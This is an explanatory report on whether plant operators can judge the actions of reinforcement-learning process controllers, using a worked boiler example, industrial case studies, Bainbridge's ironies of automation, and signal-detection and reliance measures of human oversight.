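# Can plant operators judge a learned control action, and what explanations help them?

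## Plant operators and learned controllers

Plant operators run refineries, chemical works, power stations and similar installations, usually from a control room. They move few valves by hand, because automatic controllers hold most temperatures, pressures, flows and levels steady. The operators set goals for these controllers, watch them and step in when something goes wrong. Engineers call this supervisory control. In recent years some plants have added learned controllers, whose rules for acting come from training on data or in simulation instead of being written by an engineer. A learned controller either advises the operator or adjusts the plant directly, and its owners may retrain it from time to time.

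When a learned controller opens a valve or advises opening one, the operator has to judge whether the change suits the plant at that moment. If a controller follows a written rule, the operator can learn it. But a learned controller's rule is often contained in thousands of numerical parameters that nobody can read as a procedure, and retraining may change it. Operators may not be able to judge such actions well, and an explanation on a screen may not help them.

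### The control room and its layers

A shift begins with a handover, in which the outgoing operator explains what is running, what is broken and what the production plan requires. After that, the incoming operator mostly watches trend lines, plant schematics and a list of alarms. The operator changes a target when the raw material or the demand changes, and radios a colleague outside to check a pump. On some shifts, though, a great deal happens at once. Control Global's *Honeywell previews Experion Cognition release* (2026) gives figures from Colin Hams, an offering manager at the automation company Honeywell. Hams said operators can supervise hundreds of variables in steady running but can actively follow only three to five during a start-up or an upset, when manual interventions may climb from a few an hour to hundreds. These figures are best read as a vendor's estimate, because Hams was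 presenting a product meant to reduce that workload.

Several layers of control lie between the operator and the pipes. The lowest layer consists of sensors and valves. Simple feedback loops form the layer above, and each loop compares one measurement with its setpoint (its target value) and moves one valve to reduce the difference. Most loops use proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, a formula whose three terms respond to the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change.

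Many plants add model predictive control (MPC) on top of the loops to handle variables that affect one another. At each step, an MPC program uses an explicit model of the plant to predict what different sequences of actions would do over the coming minutes or hours. It picks the best sequence that stays within stated limits, carries out only the first move, and then repeats the calculation with fresh measurements. Its output is usually a set of new setpoints for the loops below.

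An independent safety system has its own sensors and logic. When a critical measurement crosses a hard limit, it trips the plant by cutting off fuel, closing valves or stopping machines, without needing an operator's approval.

Operators need to judge a learned controller's actions even in a plant with a safety system, because a trip prevents only the worst outcomes. A trip is also expensive; Hams put the cost of a single unplanned outage at more than $2 million in some cases. Well before a trip, a plant can waste fuel, wear out its valves, make product that nobody will buy, or drift so close to a limit that the next disturbance carries it over. No safety system reacts to any of these problems, so the operator has to notice them.

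### A boiler

For example, a boiler may supply steam to a chemical works. Water sits in a steel drum and the tubes connected to it. A gas burner heats the tubes, and steam leaves the top of the drum for the units that need it. A pump replaces the water that boils away. If there is too little water, the tubes overheat and may burst, and if there is too much, water gets into the steam pipes and damages the equipment they supply. Pressure rises when the burner adds more heat than the departing steam carries off, and falls when it adds less.

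The instruments measure the drum's water level, steam pressure, steam flow, feedwater flow, fuel flow and the oxygen left in the flue gas. The level reading can be briefly misleading after a sudden change in steam demand. The limits below are invented, but limits of this kind are common.

| Measurement | Normal | Alarm | Trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drum level, from the normal water line | within 50 mm | beyond 100 mm | beyond 200 mm, high or low |
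| Steam pressure | 40 bar | below 38 or above 42 bar | above 44 bar |
| Oxygen in the flue gas | about 3% | below 2% | none |

The goals are to meet the steam demand at 40 bar, keep the water level near its target, burn little fuel and limit wear on the equipment. These goals conflict because a boiler that runs with slightly too much air and a large reserve of heat handles a sudden rise in demand better but burns more gas all the time.

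A learned controller sets the feedwater flow and the firing rate (how hard the burner works) once a minute. Simple loops then move the valves to hold those two setpoints, and another loop matches the air to the fuel. The safety system is unchanged.

### State, action, reward and policy

Most of the learned controllers discussed here are trained with reinforcement learning, which improves a rule for acting by trying actions and scoring the results. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) sets out the parts of this method for a real heating network at a research factory in Darmstadt. The network has two engines that make both heat and electricity, a gas boiler and a controllable heat store.

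The state is the controller's input. In Darmstadt it included three temperatures from each store, the heat demand, energy prices and which machines were on. The action is what the controller can change. The Darmstadt controller could turn each heat source off or run it at one of two temperature settings, and could charge the store, discharge it or leave it idle. It made a new choice every 180 seconds. The reward is a number that scores each step. The policy is the rule for choosing an action in a given state, written as π(a | s), the probability of action a in state s.

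For the boiler, a reward for one minute might read

r = −(c·F + w₁·|P − 40| + w₂·|L| + w₃·M)

where F is the fuel burned, c its price, P the pressure in bar, L the distance of the level from its line, and M how far the controller moved its two setpoints. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ fix how much fuel a bar of pressure error is worth. Training usually takes place on a simulated boiler. The policy produces an action, the simulator computes the next state and the reward, and the training algorithm shifts the policy's parameters so that actions followed by high totals become more likely. The total is commonly a discounted sum, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, with γ a little below 1, so that later minutes count for less. Takamitsu Matsubara, whose institute developed one such algorithm with the Japanese automation company Yokogawa, put the weight on one part of this in Yokogawa (2023): "The key to reinforcement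 learning is how the reward function is designed."

Engineers can also train controllers from plant records. *DeepThermal* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes a controller for combustion in coal-fired power units. The team first fitted a simulator of the combustion to historical data, then trained the policy without experimenting on a live furnace. Four large Chinese power plants have used the system, which makes it closely comparable to the boiler here.

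A learned controller's policy reflects little beyond what the state, the reward and the training data contained. If a fitter is working on the spare feedwater pump, for example, the operator knows it, but the boiler's controller has no input for it. Another weakness is that models built purely from data may not hold far beyond the conditions under which engineers trained them, as Lawrence, Damarla and colleagues (2024) warn in *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control*.

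A plant can use the finished policy in two ways. In advisory use, the controller displays a recommended action, which takes effect only if the operator carries it out. In direct control, the controller sends the action straight to the plant, and the operator watches and can switch the controller off. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, issued in December 2025 by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and agencies in six other countries, makes much the same distinction between passive and active systems. It urges caution with active systems because "problems can escalate before operators become aware of them", and advises plants to limit active control without a human in the loop.

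That advice also depends on how often the controller acts. The boiler's controller produces 480 actions in an eight-hour shift, and the one in Darmstadt would produce 160. No operator could properly judge 480 proposals and still do the rest of the job, so a fast controller either acts directly or submits only its larger changes to the operator.

### How a learned controller changes

A model change is any update that can alter what a learned controller does in the same situation. The simplest example is retraining on new data. Even if engineers only add last winter's records, the new policy may respond to a familiar combination of pressure, level and demand with a different firing rate. Changing the reward can also alter the controller's behavior. If the plant's managers raise c after gas prices rise, the controller may begin to let pressure drop before it fires harder. Engineers may also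 change the controller's limits, such as how fast the firing rate can move, or add a sensor. If the boiler's controller gains a signal from the largest steam user, it may start to raise the firing rate before the pressure drops, and an operator who doesn't know about the new signal will see no cause for the action.

The remaining kind starts with the equipment. A boiler with a new burner or cleaned tubes responds differently to the same action, so the engineers retrain the controller. Lademann and colleagues expect this to be routine in industrial energy systems, where machines gradually lose efficiency and owners add components or sign new energy contracts. Each change may require engineers to adapt the simulator, retrain the controller, and search again for good training settings. If nobody retrains the controller, it stays the same while the process moves away from the conditions it was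 trained on, a problem CISA lists as model drift.

It is unclear how often updates will reach operators. Hams said that Honeywell keeps its AI software separate from the core control system so that plants can add new capabilities as they become available, which suggests frequent updates. By contrast, an article on Yokogawa's algorithm in PTQ's *Refining India 2025* (2025) describes it as able to work in real plants without retraining for every operational change, which suggests less frequent updates.

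### Where plants use learned control in 2026

Lawrence and colleagues found in a 2024 survey that the process industries used machine learning most widely to estimate quantities that are hard to measure, and that reinforcement learning had only niche applications. Few plants use reinforcement learning so far, though the number is growing, and nearly everything known about them comes from the companies that sell or bought the systems.

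The longest record comes from ENEOS Materials, a Japanese maker of synthetic rubber. At one distillation column, operators had been adjusting two valves about every 15 minutes because neither PID control nor more advanced conventional methods worked well enough. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026), part of coverage that Yokogawa sponsored, describes the project through the account of Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS. Engineers trained the policy on a simulator and trained it further when they could not easily explain its behaviour. For six months, operators then reviewed its recommendations and typed in the settings they accepted. After that the policy controlled the column directly, including a 35-day run in January and February 2022, and Sakura says it has continued to do so for more than four years. Operators no longer approve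 each action, but they can stop the controller, rule-based limits restrict it, and the old alarms and interlocks remain. "The AI model was never the only safety barrier", said Sakura. The companies credit it with cutting steam use by about 40% compared with manual control. Yokogawa also reported that the same model stayed in use after the plant was modified during a maintenance shutdown. This suggests that the controller is robust, but because the model stayed the same, this part of the record holds no evidence on how operators cope with a changed controller.

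Learned controllers have since been used on larger units. At ENEOS Corporation's Kawasaki refinery, a system has run a crude oil distillation unit continuously since January 2024, monitoring 24 key factors and adjusting 13 valves at once, according to Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Begin World's First AI-Based Autonomous Operation* (2024). At Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, several of Yokogawa's learned controllers directly control acid gas removal. Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025) relays initial results of 10–15% less steam and amine (the liquid that absorbs the gases) and far fewer manual interventions. In both plants, the controllers' actions take effect without anyone approving each one.

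Evonik Oxeno, part of the German chemicals group Evonik, uses a system called COMPAS to advise operators at Marl and Antwerp. Its models were trained on more than a million simulated operating scenarios. Within seconds, COMPAS recommends an efficient way to run the plant under current conditions and shows the result on a dashboard, but the operator makes the final decision. Evonik reported in November 2026 that steam consumption per unit of product had fallen by around 6% in the first applications.

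Honeywell's Experion Cognition is harder to classify because Honeywell (2026) describes it as making both "recommendations and automated decisions". Honeywell introduced the platform in June, after a live proof of concept at Borouge's petrochemical complex in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi. Borouge had announced in January that the trial was complete, but described the gains, such as up to 20% more efficiency, only as potential. Honeywell's Graeme Laycock said in Control Global's *Experion puts an expert AI assistant at each user’s elbow* (2026) that the software enacts changes "OK'd by the user", who can pause it and review what it is about to do. According to Control Global, the system can also act without human approval, such as by replacing a drifting sensor's reading with a calculated value, and part of it follows written rules instead of a trained model. Neither company specified in its announcement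 which arrangement the operators at Ruwais worked under.

### What stands in the way

Lademann and colleagues compared the learned controller at the Darmstadt heating network with the rule-based one it replaced, over 90 simulated days and then three days on the real network. In simulation, the learned controller cost less (7.2 cents per kilowatt-hour against 8.8) and kept slightly closer to the required temperature. On the real network, it cost more (8.6 cents against 8.3), and the supply temperature fell short of its target by 3.5 degrees, against 1.1 under the old rules. Three days is a short trial, and the starting conditions differed between runs. Still, the learned controller's advantages in simulation did not appear on the real network, even though the engineers had calibrated their simulator to within about 6% of measured energy use.

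Plant operators will recognize some of the obstacles they describe. Three temperature sensors are not enough to determine how much heat a layered storage tank holds, so the controller acts on incomplete information. Secure supply and machine wear have no market price, so someone has to choose their weights in the reward. Simplifying the available actions made operation steadier but may have ruled out the best ones.

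The learned controller also behaved oddly, constantly switching the heat store between charging and discharging and never starting the second engine. Lademann and colleagues think this steadied the temperatures, but it did not exploit cheap hours on the electricity market. They attribute that failure mainly to missing forecasts, the weighting and delay of rewards, and too much discounting of future rewards. They suspect that operators would be slow to accept such an unfamiliar pattern, but they did not test this with any operators. An operator would have had good reason to hesitate, because the switching was both a sensible way to keep the network stable and a symptom of faults in the controller's design.

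## What it means to judge a control action correctly

An operator judging a learned controller's action can ask four questions: Does it keep the plant within its limits? Does it serve the site's current goals? Would a different action have been better? Does it fit facts that the controller has no input for, such as a faulty sensor or ongoing maintenance? The operator may be able to answer one of these questions in seconds but be unable to answer another.

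### Four questions about one action

Suppose the boiler's steam demand is steady, its pressure reads 40.3 bar, and the controller cuts the firing rate from 70% of maximum to 62%.

Limits are the easiest thing to check. The desk shows the pressure, and the operator knows that the low alarm is at 38 bar. The operator also needs a rough forecast, because an action that looks safe now can still carry the plant over a limit in ten minutes. Here the forecast is simple, since less heat with the same steam flow means falling pressure. Drum level is harder to judge. When steam demand jumps, the drum pressure drops, the bubbles in the water expand, and the level reading rises even though the boiler is losing water. A controller that adds feedwater at that moment may be right, although it seems to be making a high level worse. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that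 people can monitor an AI system only if the relevant information is available, they notice it, and they interpret it correctly. The level reading is on the screen and hard to miss, but operators can easily misinterpret it.

Whether the cut serves the current goals depends on the afternoon's plan. Engineers set the reward's penalties for gas use and pressure errors when they trained the policy. If the outgoing shift mentioned that a large steam user starts up at three o'clock, the operator has good reason to want more heat in reserve. The operator can therefore judge this from the desk, provided somebody has passed on the plan.

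An operator can't tell from the control desk whether 62% was a better choice than 65%. That would require knowing what would have happened after a different cut, and the instruments record only what happened after this one. A simulator can estimate the difference, and an MPC program makes such comparisons at every step, but a person watching trend lines can do so only when the alternatives are far apart. A controller may therefore waste a little gas with each of its 480 actions per shift without any of them looking wrong.

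Judging an action correctly also depends on facts outside the controller's inputs. If the pressure transmitter reads a bar too high, the controller responds sensibly to the wrong pressure. The operator may discover the error by checking a second gauge or radioing a colleague to look. The fitter's work on the spare feedwater pump is easier to learn about, because the handover covers it. With no spare available, a careful operator might want extra water in the drum. But if nobody has noticed a fault yet, the operator knows no more about it than the controller has measured.

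An appropriate action is one that respects the plant's limits, serves its current goals and is reasonable given its true state. By this standard, a cut based on a false pressure reading can be inappropriate even if the policy worked as its engineers intended. The standard doesn't require the action to be the best one available, which the operator usually can't determine.

### Why a good outcome does not prove a good action

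Under this standard, an action is also judged by the information available when it was taken, not by its outcome. Suppose the controller runs down the boiler's heat reserve shortly before the three o'clock start-up, which is then postponed. The pressure never falls and the trend lines look perfect, but the action was still bad because it left the boiler unprepared for the start-up expected at the time. A sensible action can also be followed by a bad outcome, such as a pump failing a minute later.

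*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) makes a similar point about people who take advice from AI. Fok and Weld imagine two loan applications with identical details, where the AI advises the lender to approve both. One borrower repays and the other defaults. Judged by outcome, the lender was right to follow the advice in one case and wrong in the other, although nothing distinguished the two cases when the lender decided. Fok and Weld would instead call reliance appropriate when the person could expect the AI to do better than the person would alone.

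Their definition applies to the person rather than the action, so an operator can meet it and still accept an action that fails the standard above. For example, an operator may have good reasons to accept a cut that is inappropriate because it is based on a sensor fault nobody could have noticed. An investigation that blames the operator for this confuses an inappropriate action with poor judgment by the operator.

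Outcomes are still worth recording, because hundreds of them under similar conditions are good evidence about a controller. Any single outcome is weak evidence, and in a slow process it also arrives late.

### Bainbridge's impossible task

The best-known argument that operators cannot do this job is older than any of these controllers. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made it in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper that dealt mainly with the process industries.

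1. Engineers install a computer because it can do the job better than the operator.
2. If engineers can fully specify the decisions, a computer makes them faster than a person, takes more factors into account and applies more precise criteria.
3. The operator therefore cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules correctly.
4. The operator can only judge at a higher level whether the computer's decisions are "acceptable".
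5. That judgement depends on human reasoning, and engineers brought in the computer because human reasoning was not adequate here.

So when the operator and the computer disagree, there is no good reason to prefer the operator's view. Bainbridge concluded that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task."

Speed is the smaller problem because engineers can slow a computer down. Bainbridge wrote that if operators must monitor the details of the computer's decisions, it has to use methods, criteria and a pace they can follow, even if that makes it less efficient. Otherwise, an operator who disagrees with the computer can't trace its decisions back to where the disagreement began. Her second premise doesn't cover learned controllers, because nobody specified their decisions as rules. The operator therefore has no rules to check a learned controller against, however much time there is.

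The argument remains relevant. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) reports a modern version, in which the main purpose of many AI systems is to decide better than human experts. Strauch (2017), in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, used later accidents to argue that the problems remained. But the first premise should be questioned more than it usually is. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, restate it as the claim that automation does the job "more reliably, or cheaper". A plant that bought a controller to save labor has not shown that its operators judge badly. In Darmstadt, the learned controller did worse on the real network than the written rules it replaced.

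Even if the premise is true, there are three replies to consider.

Checking a decision can be easier than making it. In Fok and Weld's maze example, finding a route may take a long search, but anyone can confirm a highlighted route by tracing it. Similarly, if a boiler controller displayed its predicted pressure for the next ten minutes, the operator could compare the curve with the alarm limits, though this check would depend on the prediction being sound. The advantage disappears when people must judge which option is best. If a maze has three exits and the AI draws a path to the one it labels nearest, the path shows only that this exit can be reached. Fok and Weld conjecture that people would need to see the shortest routes to all three exits to check that claim.

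Checking can also do more harm than good. Bainbridge cites a study by A. R. Ephrath in which a system performed worse with computer assistance, because the operator still made the decisions and also had to check the computer. Her source was a conference talk and she gives no figures, so the study is stronger evidence that this can happen than that it is typical.

**Operators have information that the controller lacks.** A controller can outperform an operator over a year and still do worse in situations the operator recognizes. Fok and Weld give the example of automatic camera exposure, which is usually accurate but can fail in snow, where experienced photographers override it. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) explain in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that if an AI system's errors are random, a person can't tell when they will occur and should follow either the AI or their own judgment,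 whichever is right more often. If the errors are systematic, the person may learn to recognize them. For example, an operator knows when the spare pump is out of service, and so could learn that the controller errs whenever it is.

Hollnagel and Dekker go further and argue that technical systems work largely because people make up for what designers failed to foresee. They describe anesthesia teams who had to reconfigure a new monitoring system before every operation to follow rapid changes in blood pressure. This is good evidence that people adapt to poor designs, but weaker evidence that they catch a machine's bad decisions. The operator's advantage can also disappear. An override that made sense last month may be a mistake once engineers give the boiler's controller a signal for the pump's status.

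**People can recognize gross errors by a controller more skilled than they are.** For example, an operator can see that the boiler's controller should not fire harder at 43 bar. Bainbridge accepted that catastrophic failures are relatively easy to identify, but worried that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by correcting for its effects. If a boiler tube starts to leak, the controller adds feedwater and the level trend stays flat. An operator who watches only the level won't see a problem until the pump can't keep up, but one who also compares the feedwater flow with the steam flow may notice earlier that more water is going in than steam is coming out. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* mentions cases in which operators did catch errors by automated systems, but describes the research on human oversight as mixed.

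Bainbridge's argument is therefore strongest when the operator must judge whether a better action was available. An operator who second-guesses a good controller on that point will probably do harm. Checking an action against limits, goals and unmeasured facts is difficult but possible, at least for an operator who has kept up the skill and has the time.

### Hits, false alarms and bias

Researchers can measure how well operators judge control actions. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for judgements on imperfect evidence, separates a person's ability to distinguish two kinds of cases from their general readiness to give one answer. In their theoretical paper *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) propose using it to study how people oversee AI. They call the ability to detect errors sensitivity and the readiness to report them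 response bias. They also point out that anyone measuring how well people detect unfair outputs must first choose a standard of fairness. Similarly, someone must decide which control actions were inappropriate before anyone can count how many the operator caught.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 actions are inappropriate, and an operator rejects 80% of the inappropriate actions (the hit rate H) and 10% of the appropriate ones (the false alarm rate F). The operator then makes 16 correct rejections and 98 wrong ones, so about one in seven rejections is justified. This share is low mostly because inappropriate actions are rare, though it may make the operator look incompetent.

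The theory assumes that every action arouses some amount of suspicion. For appropriate actions the amounts form a bell curve, and for inappropriate ones they form a curve of the same width with a higher center. The operator rejects any action whose suspicion passes a certain threshold. The distance between the two centers, in standard deviations, is d′ (pronounced "d prime"), which measures discrimination:

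d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0. For this operator, d′ = z(0.8) − z(0.1) ≈ 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12. A d′ of 0 would mean that the operator rejected both kinds of action equally often. A second number gives the position of the threshold:

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

If c is 0, the threshold lies midway between the two centers. A positive c means that the operator is reluctant to reject.

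Suppose managers complain about the 98 needless rejections and the operator becomes more accepting. The hit rate drops to 60% and the false alarm rate to 3%.

| | Before the complaint | After the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate actions rejected, of 20 | 16 | 12 |
| Appropriate actions rejected, of 980 | 98 | about 29 |
| Actions accepted | 88.6% | 95.9% |
| Correct judgements | 89.8% | 96.3% |
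| d′ | 2.12 | 2.13 |
| c | 0.22 | 0.81 |

Acceptance and accuracy have both risen, but the operator is no better at telling correct actions from incorrect ones. Accuracy is a particularly poor measure here because someone who accepted all 1,000 actions without looking would be right 98% of the time.

The change may still be a good one. The operator now lets through four more inappropriate actions and spares about 69 appropriate ones, which is worthwhile if a miss costs less than about 17 needless rejections. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, gives the general rule for the best threshold. In terms of control actions, it is

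β* = [P(appropriate) / P(inappropriate)] × [(V_CR + C_FA) / (V_H + C_M)]

The operator should reject an action once the evidence is β* times as likely to come from an inappropriate action as from an appropriate one, where β* = [P(appropriate) / P(inappropriate)] × [(V_CR + C_FA) / (V_H + C_M)]. V_CR and V_H are the values of accepting a good action and of rejecting a bad one, and C_FA and C_M are the costs of a false alarm and of a miss. With 980 appropriate actions to 20 inappropriate ones, the first factor is 49. Operators should therefore demand strong evidence before rejecting an action, unless a miss would be very harmful, as it sometimes is on a boiler.

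The best threshold also depends on what other systems report. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) shows that a person working with an automated classifier should use two thresholds, with the lower one for cases where the classifier has raised an alert. If a separate program flagged unusual actions by the boiler's controller, the operator would be right to reject flagged actions on less evidence than unflagged ones.

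*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) reports an online experiment in which 290 people judged whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words. Some worked alone, and others received recommendations from an AI system that was right 70% of the time. The recommendations made people more inclined to report a theme (c fell by 0.19 to 0.34, depending on the display), but neither sensitivity (d′) nor accuracy differed significantly between the groups. People who knew more about such puzzles had a higher d′, but their knowledge had no effect on c.

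Benk and Miller call the shift a hidden bias, and a comparison of accuracy would have missed it. It is less clear whether the shift did harm, because the participants without AI were very reluctant to report a theme, and recommendations made the others only somewhat less reluctant. Word puzzles are also very different from control room work, so only the method of reporting discrimination and bias separately carries over.

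An operator who catches all five inappropriate actions in a simulator session has a hit rate of 1, for which z is infinite. A standard correction adds a half to the number of hits and one to the number of cases, which gives 5.5/6, or about 0.92. A more basic obstacle to using this measure in a plant is that plant records seldom show which of the accepted actions were inappropriate, whereas experimenters using a simulator know because they inserted them.

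### Comparing the first answer with the final one

An operator who would have chosen 62% anyway has not relied on the controller by accepting 62%. Hit and false alarm rates can't reveal this, because they include only the final decision. Schemmer and colleagues therefore ask people for an answer before they see the AI's advice and again afterwards. From the two answers, they calculate two ratios:

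- Relative AI reliance: of the cases in which the first answer was wrong and the advice was right, the share in which the person switched to the advice.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases in which the first answer was right and the advice was wrong, the share in which the person kept the first answer.

Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance exclude cases in which the person's first answer and the advice agree, because nobody can tell from those what the person relied on. Suppose that an operator on a simulator writes down a firing rate before seeing the controller's. In 20 cases the operator's figure is inappropriate and the controller's is fine, and the operator switches in 12 of them, so relative AI reliance is 60%. In another 10 cases the operator's figure is fine and the controller's is inappropriate, and the operator keeps the original figure in 7 of them, so relative self-reliance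 is 70%.

Neither ratio means much on its own. Schemmer and colleagues ran an online experiment in which 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Among those who received advice without explanations, relative self-reliance was 72% and relative AI reliance was 30%. The researchers took the 72% as a sign that people could recognize wrong advice. But the 30% means that people also kept wrong first answers 70% of the time when the advice was right. They kept their first answers almost equally often whether those answers were right or wrong, which looks more like reluctance to change their minds than an ability to tell good advice from bad.

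Simpler measures are even easier to misread. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines the agreement fraction as the share of all decisions that match the system's, and the switch fraction as the share of initial disagreements in which the person switches to the system's answer. Both rise when people follow the system more often, even if they judge its answers no better. A rise in appropriate reliance can also mislead. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations increased appropriate reliance slightly, but their effect on whether people followed advice did not differ measurably between correct and incorrect advice.

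Good reliance doesn't guarantee good results either. Fok and Weld imagine two people using an AI system that is right only 10% of the time. Both can always tell when it is right. Alone, one is right in 80% of cases and the other in 50%. With the system, they reach 82% and 55%. Their reliance is equally good, but one still performs far better. Recording first answers helps here too. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) explains that researchers can then calculate how well the best possible combination of the person's information and the AI's would have done.

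Researchers have not settled on one measure. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments. Ten measured reliance by final decisions alone, ten used the two ratios, and two measured whether the AI's influence helped or harmed the person's decision. In 20 of the 22, the participants were lay people or crowd workers, so the measures have had little testing on experts.

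The ratios are also harder to apply to control actions than to hotel reviews. An operator may favor 66% where the controller chooses 62%, and if both are appropriate, the disagreement counts toward neither ratio. Having operators write down a figure before they see the recommendation also takes time, so a plant could ask for it only on a sample of actions. The ENEOS operators who reviewed a learned controller's recommendations for six months were well placed to provide such data. A log of what they accepted would give an acceptance rate, but the ratios would also require a record of what each operator intended to do before seeing the recommendation.

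## Why wrong actions are hard to spot in time

An operator might need an hour to recognize a wrong action but have only ten minutes before the plant trips. Plant conditions keep changing while the operator thinks, and the instruments may at first show nothing unusual, or even the opposite of what is happening.

### The time budget

Catching a wrong action takes five steps. The operator has to notice that something is wrong, diagnose it, decide what to do, and do it. The plant then needs time to respond, because a pump must speed up and water must reach the drum. The operator prevents a trip only if

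t_notice + t_diagnose + t_decide + t_act + t_respond < t_limit

where t_limit is the time between the wrong action and the trip.

Suppose the boiler's controller sets the feedwater too low and the drum level falls by 20 mm a minute. If the level starts at normal, it reaches the alarm, 100 mm below normal, after 5 minutes and the trip, 200 mm below, after 10. An attentive operator notices after 2.5 minutes, when the level is 50 mm below normal and leaves its normal band. The operator might then take 2 minutes to diagnose the problem, 1 minute to decide what to do and half a minute to act, and the extra feedwater might take another 1.5 minutes to stop the fall.

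| Minutes | Attentive operator | Operator who waits for the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 2.5 | 5 |
| Diagnose, decide and act | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Boiler responds | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Total | 7.5 | 10 |
| Left before the trip | 2.5 | 0 |

In this case, the alarm comes too late. More generally, if the level falls by r mm a minute, the attentive operator has 150/r minutes between noticing and the trip. The remaining steps take 5 minutes, so the operator can prevent the trip only if the level falls more slowly than 30 mm a minute. An operator who waits for the alarm has only 100/r minutes, which lowers the limit to 20 mm a minute. At 40 mm a minute, neither can prevent the trip.

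The attentive operator steps in six minutes after the wrong action, and by then the controller has taken at least five more actions. Each may look like a sensible response to the one before. The operator could save time by switching the controller off before diagnosing the problem, but would then have to run the boiler by hand without knowing what was wrong.

Operators often respond late or not at all. *Shadow operator* (Yang, Shao and colleagues, 2023) cites an analysis of human error in accidents, in which 40% of the errors were failures to act, 31% were delays, and 24% were actions that made matters worse.

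### A level that rises while the boiler loses water

In the example above, the level at least moved in the right direction from the start. After a jump in steam demand, it doesn't.

Suppose the boiler turns 500 kg of water into steam each minute and the pump supplies the same amount. A large steam user starts up and raises the steam flow to 600 kg a minute. The burner can't supply the extra heat at once, so the pressure falls and the bubbles in the water expand. The lower pressure also lowers the boiling point, so some of the water flashes into steam and the mixture swells further. Meanwhile the boiler has a net loss of 100 kg of water a minute, which lowers the level in this drum by about 15 mm a minute. As the burner catches up and the pressure recovers, the swelling disappears.

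If nobody changes the feedwater, the level might move as follows, in millimeters from the normal line:

| Minutes after the jump | Effect of lost water | Effect of swelling | Level reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −15 | +60 | +45 |
| 2 | −30 | +50 | +20 |
| 3 | −45 | +30 | −15 |
| 4 | −60 | +15 | −45 |
| 5 | −75 | 0 | −75 |

The right action is to add water immediately, but after one minute the operator sees a level 45 mm too high and a controller adding water. If the operator then trusted the level and cut the feedwater by 100 kg a minute, the boiler would lose water twice as fast, and by the fifth minute the level would be 135 mm low, well past the alarm.

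The correct action can also seem to fail. Feedwater is colder than the water in the drum, so adding more of it makes some bubbles collapse, and the level reading may dip before it rises. An operator who adds water to a low drum and sees the level drop further may blame the valve.

When a reading first moves in the opposite direction to its final change, control engineers call it an inverse response. They usually deal with it by giving the level controller the steam and feedwater flows as well as the level. The operator can also compare the two flows. If 600 kg of steam leaves each minute and only 500 kg of feedwater enters, the boiler is losing water whatever the level reads. Without that comparison, the operator has to wait for the reading to turn, which takes two to three minutes here. A learned controller may have picked up the pattern in training and so act before the reading turns. Its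 correct actions would then look wrong when the operator most needs to decide quickly.

### An accident and a training experiment

Yang and colleagues describe an accident at a working plant in Nanjing, China, that distills very cold air into oxygen, nitrogen and argon. When the steelworks it supplies needs more oxygen, the operators have 20 minutes to raise output by 5%. Doing this by hand takes 80 to 100 adjustments, so the plant used an MPC program for the job and had the operators supervise it.

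During one such change, an engineer's calibration caused an important argon measurement to read about 2.6% below its true value. In response, the program steered the plant toward a nitrogen blockage, which disrupts the distillation of argon. The operators did not understand its unusual actions and switched it off only when an indicator fell to 97% and set off an alarm. They were then slow to correct the plant by hand, and the indicator dropped below 92%, where production has to stop. The accident lasted six hours, wasted a large amount of argon and disrupted steel production.

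These operators did what the second operator in the boiler example did, and the alarm came too late for them too. The program was not a learned controller, but the same false reading could cause a learned controller to act wrongly.

After the accident, the team built a training program called the shadow operator, in which an MPC program acts as the instructor. The instructor can demonstrate a change in output, share the work with a trainee, give advice or take over. It can also make deliberate mistakes, such as pursuing wrong targets, moving valves in an uncoordinated way or acting on false measurements. The trainee has to decide whether to keep trusting it.

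The team selected two novices of similar ability from a group of five. The shadow operator trained one, and the plant's chief operator trained the other. In 27 tests of manual control, the shadow operator's trainee scored lower at first but higher from the ninth test on. Over the last six tests, that trainee averaged 91.7 points out of 100, compared with 85.3 for the chief operator's trainee.

Both then supervised the program during three simulated changes in output. In each, the program started making wrong decisions at a set time. Even the fastest takeover came 114 seconds after the wrong decisions began. The program acts every 30 seconds, so it had time for at least three more actions. Yang and colleagues attribute the delay to the time a wrong decision takes to show in the plant's measurements. The novice trained by the shadow operator took over earlier and scored higher, and Yang and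 colleagues attribute this to familiarity with how the program normally behaves.

Each condition had only one participant, so the different results could simply reflect differences between the two people. Every run also contained errors, so the experiment provides little evidence of how often either novice would have interrupted a program that was working properly. Someone who was generally more inclined to take over would also have done well. The 114-second delay is more informative, because even people who knew they were being tested on takeovers needed that long. But it was measured with two novices at one slow plant, and a skilled operator might be faster.

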